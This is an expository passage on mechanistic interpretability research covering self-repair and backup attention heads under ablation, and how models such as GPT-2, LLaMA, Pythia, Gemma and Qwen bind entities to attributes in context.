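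The last layer of GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident in its answer in two ways. Most of the layer's heads attend to the first token, and some of them write common tokens such as "the" and "and", which dilute the answer. The MLP then pushes the residual stream towards an average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by how common each token is. Lv and colleagues blocked the heads' attention to earlier tokens and subtracted the constant part of the MLP's output, estimated by regression. The probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

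L10H7 has a similar overall effect, because it spreads the model's probability over more tokens, while most heads concentrate it. But copy suppression applies only to a token that appears earlier in the text, and "Paris" is not in the prompt. When Lv and colleagues removed the country's identity from the outputs of L10H7 and L11H10, GPT-2 Small's other main copy suppression head, the change mainly raised "France" and raised "Paris" only slightly. The last layer lowers "Paris" without attending to any earlier copy of it, by adding support for common words.

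The MLP part of the last-layer effect carried over to Llama-2-7B better than the attention part. Subtracting the constant part of the last MLP's output again made the correct answer more likely. However, the last layer's attention heads raise the answer's probability instead of diluting it, and only one of them attends mainly to the first token. It is also unclear whether Llama's MLP pushes towards the average token, because Lv and colleagues had the training text needed to calculate that average only for GPT-2.

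## Self-repair and backup heads after ablation

Later components can offset the ablation of earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. When a researcher removes the heads that copy a name to the output, a suppression head has less to suppress, so the name's logit falls by less than the copying heads were adding. Other heads may also start copying the name.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first known case of self-repair, in GPT-2 Small, using the prompts about Mary and John. When they removed the three name movers, other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. Wang and colleagues documented eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

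*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how many logits each group of heads adds directly to the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Model's total preference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

MLPs and other components supply the rest of the total. The name movers' direct contribution nearly equals the whole preference, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that they account for about a tenth of it. Removing only the eight backups also lowers the preference little (0.30). Removing all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the reductions from removing them one at a time.

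### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair by comparing two changes. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component:

DE = w · c

where c is the vector the head writes and w is the output layer's direction for the correct token, adjusted for the final normalisation. Then

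self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the correct answer. The researcher replaces its output with what it writes on unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing to that answer, so ΔDE = −2.0. The answer's logit would also fall by 2.0 if no later component reacted, but it falls by only 0.8. Self-repair is therefore −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2 logits, or 60% of what the head was adding. If the logit had fallen by 2.5 instead, self-repair would be −0.5, meaning later components contributed 0.5 logits less without the head, presumably because they relied on its output.

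A head that only passes information to other heads has a direct effect near zero, so this measure can't show whether another head has replaced it in that role.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts.

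"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The expected drop was at least as large as the direct effect, since losing a layer might also disrupt later ones. In the paper's worked examples, attention layer 20 increased its contribution after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also compensated by lowering it less after the ablation.

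McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it must have some other cause, at least in that model. Dropout would otherwise be an obvious explanation, because it switches off random parts of a network during training, which rewards a model for having backup components.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Their models included Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and the original Llama-7B. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the others. For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

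Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair, so the phenomenon recurs across families. The repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and it varied greatly between heads and between tokens. In Pythia-410M, head 14 of layer 20 sometimes had a large direct effect, but that effect did not clearly predict how much the logit would change when Rushing and Nanda removed the head. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, and the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head. Because of this variation, a fixed correction such as "add 70% to every ablation result" would not account for self-repair.

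Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. This is odd, because Pythia's attention heads and MLP work in parallel within a layer, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. What remains is LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the output layer reads it. LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head that supports the correct answer often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the stream. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then for a last-layer head

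Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

With a logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a ΔDE of −2.0, the logit falls by 1.84 instead of 2.0.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for self-repair of around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. Llama normalises slightly differently, but the same arithmetic applies. This part of self-repair should therefore recur in any model with this kind of normalisation, whatever the model has learned.

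The size of the rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with output from other text, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Two teams could therefore get different results from the same head because they ablated it differently.

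### Repair without a replacement

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual neurons in the last MLP. When an earlier head raises a token's logit, some of these neurons lower it, which Rushing and Nanda call erasure. Ablating the head weakens this erasure, so the logit falls less than it otherwise would.

The head that adds 2.0 logits could show self-repair for this reason alone. Suppose neurons normally respond to it by subtracting 1.2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the answer's logit falls by 0.8 and the formula again gives 1.2 logits of self-repair. But no component has replaced the head, and the ablation correctly measured its net contribution of 0.8. The formula alone can't distinguish this case from one with a real backup.

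A few neurons often account for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, compensated for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But different prompts involve different neurons. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the strongest repairing neurons were mostly ones that erase in the intact model, while in Llama-7B only the very strongest was, on average. Rushing and Nanda examined only one head per model here, so this difference may not be typical of the families.

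### Copy suppression and the 39% figure

Copy suppression heads produce self-repair in much the same way as the erasing neurons. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 Small and measured each later head's contribution to the preference for "Mary" before (x) and after (y). The share of self-repair due to head c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all the heads after the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10, the two main copy suppression heads, account for 39% between them. Once the name movers are gone, the prediction of "Mary" is much weaker, so the two heads attend less to that name and stop pushing it down as hard.

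Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" while the name movers are copying it and more once the copying stops, and their attention to it raises its logit. McDougall and colleagues removed the output-layer direction for "Mary" from the signal that the name movers send to later heads. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output.

The suppression heads also act as backups for each other. If a researcher removes L10H7, L11H10 often suppresses the token instead, so single ablations can understate copy suppression as well as copying. Copy suppression's 39% share of self-repair applies to one task in GPT-2 Small, and the share could well be smaller in Pythia, where copy suppression is weaker.

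"Backup" may be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes move names on other text even when the model is intact. The backups also started moving names in the original task when they received the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that several heads can do the same task, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the others don't need to. They also mention some evidence against this hypothesis, which is that induction heads don't seem to have such replacements in their informal experience.

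### Finding backups by ablating twice

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head when a researcher ablates heads one at a time. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads. Its score is

score of head u = E(effect of removing u after the primary heads) − E(effect of removing u alone)

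where E measures the size of the change in the model's predictions. The subtraction matters because some heads are important in both conditions, and only the increase suggests a backup.

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 Small, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Ablating each candidate on its own gave an AUC of 0.60. Ablating each candidate after removing the name movers gave 0.76, and the difference between the two conditions gave 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

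Despite the 0.94, only four of the method's top eight heads are documented backups, and the top 20 contain about six. The other four in the top eight may still contribute to repair, since the documented list may be incomplete. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not compensate. The preference for "Mary" fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads.

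They also tried the method on other families, but with a different task. They gave eight models sequences of random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, and removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten more. The table shows the resulting damage divided by the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | Next-strongest induction heads |
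|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in every model, but that is a weak test. In three of the eight models, single ablation found a set of heads whose removal did more damage, and so did taking the next-ranked induction heads. Damage also doesn't show that a head is a backup, because removing heads that were already helping with the repetition would cause it too. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that documented backups exist only for GPT-2 Small. Their experiment doesn't establish whether Llama, Gemma or Qwen has backup name movers.

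### Correction without ablation, and recovery from damaged text

Layers can also offset each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that value, if two vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

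When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in Llama 3 should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. GPT-2 lacks this source of self-repair, so the amount measured in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer families. This effect probably overlaps only partly with Rushing and Nanda's results, because the corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and the self-repair of single heads appears mainly in later ones.

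Recovering from damaged input is different from recovering from ablated heads. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts to five models from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models often still gave the right answer. Patching showed that the damaged positions mattered most in early layers, while undamaged positions, and finally the last position, mattered more in later layers. But every head was intact in these runs, and the models could use the remaining words. A model that copes well with a missing word might still cope badly with a missing head, so these results are not evidence of backup heads in those families.

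### Small effects in a new model

If a researcher ablates a head in Llama that attends to "Mary" and the preference for "Mary" falls by only a tenth, the small drop does not show that the mechanism is absent. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 Small, which has the mechanism, has about the same effect. The researcher can also measure the head's direct effect. If that is small too, the head probably does not write the answer itself. If it is large, later components are offsetting the loss, and the researcher still has to find out whether they include a backup.

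Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit discovery despite this problem. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom hide the most important ones. Repair is more likely to hide borderline heads, or heads studied on narrow tasks, where it can be complete. Many claims about mechanisms concern such tasks.

Self-repair also affects which heads researchers choose to study. Dahiya and Blondin selected Pythia's suppressing heads by ablating each head separately, so they could have missed one with an effective backup. Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads in groups, which makes such a miss less likely if the group includes the backups.

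## Swapping activations to find binding IDs in LLaMA and Pythia

Swapping activations can test a hypothesis more precisely than ablating them, because a hypothesis about what the activations contain also predicts which wrong answer the model should give after a swap. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used swaps in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* to study how a model tracks which facts in a prompt belong together.

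### The binding-ID hypothesis

In Feng and Steinhardt's main example, the prompt states that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then asks which city Bob lives in. A model can learn from its training text that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but not that this particular Bob lives there, since another prompt may place him elsewhere. The link between Bob and Thailand must therefore be in the activations the model computes as it reads the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt call the names entities, the countries attributes, and the task of linking them the binding problem.

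Their hypothesis is that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, a binding ID, which doesn't depend on the name or the country. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches his. In the additive form of the hypothesis, each activation is a content vector plus an ID vector:

activation at entity e of pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

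activation at attribute a of pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The activation at "France" is then f_A(France) + b_A(0). The vectors b_E(0) and b_A(0) can differ, as long as later layers match them to each other.

A model could also solve the problem by storing Thailand directly in the activation at "Bob", or by matching names to countries using their positions in the text.

### Replacing and moving whole activations

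The first test is for factorizability, meaning that each activation contains only its own content and an ID. Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA-30B, from Meta's first Llama generation, on two prompts with different names and countries. In every layer, they replaced the activation at one token of the first prompt with the activation at the matching token of the second.

Suppose the second prompt starts with Carol and Italy. "Italy" has ID 0, like "France", so replacing the activation at "France" with the one at "Italy" should make the model answer "Rome" for Alice and leave Bob's answer unchanged. If the activation at "Italy" recorded Carol instead of an ID, it would not match Alice. The model's probabilities followed the binding-ID prediction. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at both the name and the country, the model gave the right city for the new name and roughly equal probabilities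 to all the cities for the old one.

The researchers kept the activations at later context tokens fixed during these replacements. The experiment therefore tests what information the replaced activations contain, but not how the model put it there. It doesn't identify the heads that assign the binding IDs or compare those heads across models.

The second test checks whether binding depends on position. LLaMA and Pythia encode position by rotating queries and keys, so a researcher can change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two names one step at a time until the names had traded places, then did the same with the countries. A model that matched names to countries by position would have switched its answers.

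Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect, because a country in a later position became more likely whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, which may arise because rotary encoding tends to reduce attention to distant tokens. They correct for it by subtracting each country's median log probability across questions. GPT-2 doesn't use rotary encoding, so a researcher can't repeat this test on it in the same way.

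Binding IDs may record order even though they pass the position test. The model computed the activations while Bob was in the second sentence, and moving them afterwards does not erase that information, so ID 1 might mean "second pair". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) argues that order information causally affects binding and that Feng and Steinhardt did not capture it.

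### Exchanging only the ID vectors

Mean interventions test the additive form by changing the ID and leaving the content alone. Feng and Steinhardt could not isolate an ID vector, but they could estimate the difference between two of them:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They subtracted activations at the first country from activations at the second and averaged over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the activation at "France" should give it Bob's ID:

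f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

Subtracting the same difference at "Thailand" gives that country Alice's ID. The model should then answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. Swapping the names' IDs instead should have the same result, while swapping both pairs of IDs should restore the original answers.

The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, measured against the original pairing. The last two columns are for random vectors of the same length.

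| IDs exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An answer counts as correct if the right city scores higher than the other person's city after the correction for position. A model without information about the pairs would be right about half the time, so accuracies near zero mean the model matched each person with the other's city. The random vectors had no such effect, so the size of the change doesn't explain the switch. The measure compares only the two cities, so it doesn't show how often the model would write either one.

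Swapping the IDs also affects reasoning that depends on which person is paired with which city. In a harder task, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-65B additional facts in the question, such as "the person living in Paris likes tan", then asked which colour one of the people likes. Accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when they swapped the IDs on one side of the pairing, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they swapped both.

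In LLaMA-13B, the researchers gave both pairs the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added different combinations of ID differences to see which ones restored accuracy. Most combinations worked if the two pairs' vectors were far enough apart, including combinations outside the range of the measured IDs. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which the model distinguishes nearby vectors poorly.

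### Using ID vectors from other tasks

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether LLaMA-30B uses the same ID vectors for different tasks. In capitals prompts with three people, they replaced the differences between the ID vectors with differences estimated on another task.

| Source of the ID differences | Example of the source text | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 |
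| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | The square is green | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name followed by a description of the person | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 |
| No vectors added | – | 0.30 |

Chance is 0.33. The vectors from parallel lists did almost as well as the task's own vectors, even though parallel lists name all the people before any country. The IDs therefore can't depend on the name and the country being in the same clause. The vectors from biographies did worst, probably because each description is about a sentence long, while the method estimates a vector for a single token.

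This transfer is between tasks within one model, so it doesn't imply that ID vectors from LLaMA would work in Pythia.

### The comparison with Pythia

To compare the two families, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the ID differences separately in each model. They used capitals prompts with three people and shifted the IDs in a cycle, so that the model should assign each person another's city. In both families, the models' answers followed the shift, more reliably in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that every sufficiently large model in the two families uses binding IDs. They don't say how many parameters make a model "sufficiently large", which makes the claim harder to refute, because a model that fails the test might just be too small.

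The evidence for Pythia is narrower than for LLaMA. Feng and Steinhardt report the factorizability, position and transfer tests for LLaMA models, but only the mean interventions for Pythia. The mean interventions show that adding the estimated vectors redirects Pythia's answers, but Pythia might still fail one of the other tests.

Pythia provides cleaner evidence about scale, however, because Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that they trained the 7B and 13B models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The difference between LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-30B could therefore come partly from the additional training.

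Small models may also fail for reasons unrelated to binding. The capitals task requires a model to know each country's capital, and a model that can't answer the original question gives no correct answers for the swap to redirect.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a company preprint, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested Pythia on prompts that don't require such knowledge. Each prompt listed six entities with a task for each, then some distracting tokens, and ended with a question about one entity's task. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct task from the residual stream at the end of the question. By the end of pretraining, the probe's accuracy was 0.65–0.71 in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. In the 160M and 410M models, it was close to 0.167, the accuracy expected from guessing among the six.

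These results fit a threshold somewhere between 410M and 1B parameters better than a steady increase with size. They support the scale effect only indirectly, because the probe detects the retrieved answer rather than an ID vector. A small model could assign IDs correctly and then fail to use them. Even Pythia-1.4B answered 272 of 400 test prompts incorrectly, but a probe could still detect the correct task on 225 of those, so wrong answers are poor evidence that a model has not bound the pairs.

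### Direct binding in multiple-choice questions

Binding IDs don't explain every binding task, even in LLaMA-based models. Feng and Steinhardt also studied prompts that list two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before a film review that the model has to classify by giving the letter. LLaMA-30B could not do this when the options came first, so they used Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

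Feng and Steinhardt took a second prompt with the two letters exchanged and copied activations from the ends of its option lines into the first prompt. Copying those at the last fragment of each option word and the space after it was enough to reverse almost all the answers. Under the binding-ID hypothesis, this should have changed nothing, because "Negative" was the first option in both prompts and its activation should have had the same content and the same ID. The activation must have contained the letter itself, which they call direct binding.

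The multiple-choice result comes from one task and one fine-tuned model, so the cause could be the task or the fine-tuning. Instruction tuning alone probably doesn't explain it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used descriptions of two people to find a binding subspace in Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. If the task is the cause, testing another model family only on multiple-choice questions could miss binding IDs that the model uses in other tasks.

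### The case for convergence

Feng and Steinhardt found that large models in "two unrelated LM families" learned the same strategy, and they speculate that models converge on the same representations as they grow. They suggest that natural text and the general design of language models may favour certain representations, whatever the exact dataset or settings. If so, findings from one large model would apply to others.

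Neither LLaMA nor Pythia started from the other's weights, but their training data overlaps, since LLaMA's includes a collection of books from the Pile, Pythia's corpus. Both are transformers with rotary position encoding, which Touvron and colleagues credit to GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model. They differ in how they normalise activations and in whether attention and the MLP run in parallel, so binding IDs don't seem to depend on those choices. With only two families, it is hard to say more about which shared features matter.

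Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the role of architecture by training small networks from scratch. Each input contained two entity–attribute pairs and a repeated entity, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The entities and attributes were arbitrary tokens in new pairings. Swapping the binding IDs made the network give the other attribute 100% of the time, both in a transformer with GPT-2 Small's design, which doesn't use rotary encoding, and in an MLP with no attention.

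The training data made more difference. The rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, and to 44% when each token always had the same role in training. This supports the idea that varied data can lead different architectures to similar solutions, but also suggests that the solution depends on the data's composition. Li and Webb's inputs always had the same five slots, so an ID for "first pair" would look the same as an ID for a slot. Li and Webb also don't establish how the MLP implements the mechanism.

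The short prompts also limit the convergence argument. Feng and Steinhardt's tests used two or three pairs, which a model can tell apart with labels as simple as "first" and "last". Larger models may all have learned this solution because the task is easy, without sharing a general method for tracking many entities. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that retrieval by a pair's place in the list becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

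## Entity binding in Gemma, Qwen and later Llama models

Studies of newer models mostly kept Feng and Steinhardt's idea that a model labels the members of a pair so it can match them. They differ from the original account on what the label records and whether the model relies on it alone. Both questions are hard to settle with two or three pairs, so several of these studies used longer lists.

### Order as the label

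In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui gave models lists of seven pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box label in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the prompt listed them. They call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

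To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the first box's activation along it in equal steps. One prompt to Llama-2-7B listed coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After one step, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". The second and third steps both gave "map", and the next three gave "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping "coat". Dai and colleagues suggest this happened because each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

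Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encodes order or token position by putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every token but leaves the order unchanged. Values along the direction still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair, and one step along the direction still tended to move the answer to the second pair.

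However, the model seems to assign ordering IDs to items whether or not they belong together, so an ID is not quite a label for a pair. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that objects and boxes appeared near each other but were unrelated, the direction encoded order almost as strongly. If an object and its box have the same ID, the model can use it to match them. The study examined only activations in the question, so it doesn't show how items in the list get their IDs.

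The edits had similar effects in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The Pythia result adds useful evidence because Feng and Steinhardt had reported only mean interventions for that model. Dai and colleagues adjusted the procedure to the model, using a step of 2.5 in layer 8 of Llama-2-7B and 0.65 in layer 10 of Llama-3-8B. Each model has a direction that encodes order and can change the answer, though its location and scale can differ between models.

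### One circuit before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information in Llama-7B. They also used seven boxes, and they named each object before its box so that the model could not answer by matching the question to earlier text. Their method, path patching, replaces only the signal from one component to another and leaves the first component's other effects unchanged.

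Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group, at the box's label in the list, collects information about that part of the list. The second group carries this information to the same label in the question, and the third moves it to the last token. The fourth group uses it to attend to the object and copy it. Their tests showed that the heads pass along the pair's position in the list, not the box's letter or the object's name.

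They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with few trained weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
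| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trained | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0.01 or less, well below the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven objects. Keeping random heads must therefore have disrupted the model's answers altogether, which makes this an easy baseline to beat. In the two arithmetic models, a new search found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

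All four models start from Llama-7B's weights, so the high faithfulness shows that the circuit remains after fine-tuning, but not that another model family would develop it. The models are similar enough that copying activations from the fine-tuned models directly into Llama-7B improved its performance.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a model could use ordering IDs to retrieve an answer through a mechanism they call a lookback. Attention heads copy a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, which sits beside a payload of information the model may need later. The copy at the later token is the pointer. When an attention head's query contains the pointer, it matches the key that contains the address, and the head copies the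 payload to the later token.

A lookback differs from an induction head, which depends on each token receiving information about the one before it. In a lookback, the model puts matching information both where it stores the payload and where it will later use the payload. This suits tasks in which the story comes before the question.

In the experiments' stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one character believes a container holds. The model uses two lookbacks in a row. In the first, each drink's token stores the ordering IDs of its character and container as an address, with the drink's own ordering ID as the payload. In the second, that ordering ID becomes the pointer, and the payload is the word for the drink.

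If the model works in these two steps, its answer should depend on the layer at which a researcher intervenes. In one example, the correct answer to the original story is "coffee", its second drink. Another story reverses the order of the characters and containers and changes the drinks, so its correct answer is "tea", its first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from this second story into Llama-3-70B-Instruct's run on the original. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the original story's first drink. "Beer" is wrong in both stories, so the activation must have held something like "first drink" rather than a particular word. Beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases because it had already retrieved the word from the second story.

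The 80 cases were all ones the model had answered correctly, so these results don't describe how it fails. Prakash and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Each story has only two drinks, so the experiments don't test longer lists.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer lists in nine instruction-tuned models of 2 to 72 billion parameters: three from Gemma 2, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the last token holds just before the model retrieves the answer. Their example prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves.

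With the positional mechanism, the last token holds the position of the pair being asked about, here the fourth, and the model retrieves the drink or food at that position. With the lexical mechanism, the last token holds the word in the question, "Tim", and the model retrieves whatever is paired with that word. With the reflexive mechanism, the last token holds a pointer to the answer itself, and the model follows it to "tea".

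All three lead to "tea", so ordinary prompts can't separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activation from this run into the first run.

| Mechanism | What the copied activation holds | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
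| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | – | tea |

The reflexive mechanism helps with questions like "Who loves tea?", which the lexical mechanism can't answer. The lexical mechanism would need the activation at "Tim" to record "tea", but "Tim" comes first and attention only reaches earlier tokens. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" onto "tea" as it reads the list. The word "tea" in the question then retrieves that pointer, and the last token uses it to find "Tim".

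A pointer to "pie" and the word "pie" itself would produce the same answer in this test. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which the first prompt doesn't mention. When they copied the activation from the layer just before retrieval, Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had no token to lead to. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later, so the model could give an answer that was absent from the first prompt.

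They also blocked attention from the word in the question to words in the list. When the answer came first in its pair, blocking attention to the word's own earlier occurrence and the token after it cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even when they blocked attention to every listed item. This fits the distinction between the two mechanisms, since the lexical one needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive one has to retrieve a pointer from the list.

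With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism determined most of Gemma-2-2B's answers when the copied position was at the beginning or end, but only about 20% when it was in the middle. Many other answers matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism, and most of the rest came from groups close to the copied position, as if the positional signal were imprecise. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last.

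The pattern held in all nine models on two tasks, and on ten tasks in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group prompt, the results still depended mainly on the number of groups. In Gemma-2-2B, however, adding 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated positional information in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

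These results explain why earlier studies could account for binding by position alone, since every pair in a list of two is either first or last. They may also explain why Feng and Steinhardt found, in multiple-choice prompts, that the activation at "Negative" contained its letter. In those prompts the answer was the letter, and it came before the word paired with it, an order that favours the reflexive mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt didn't test whether the activation held the letter or a pointer to it.

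### How much position explains

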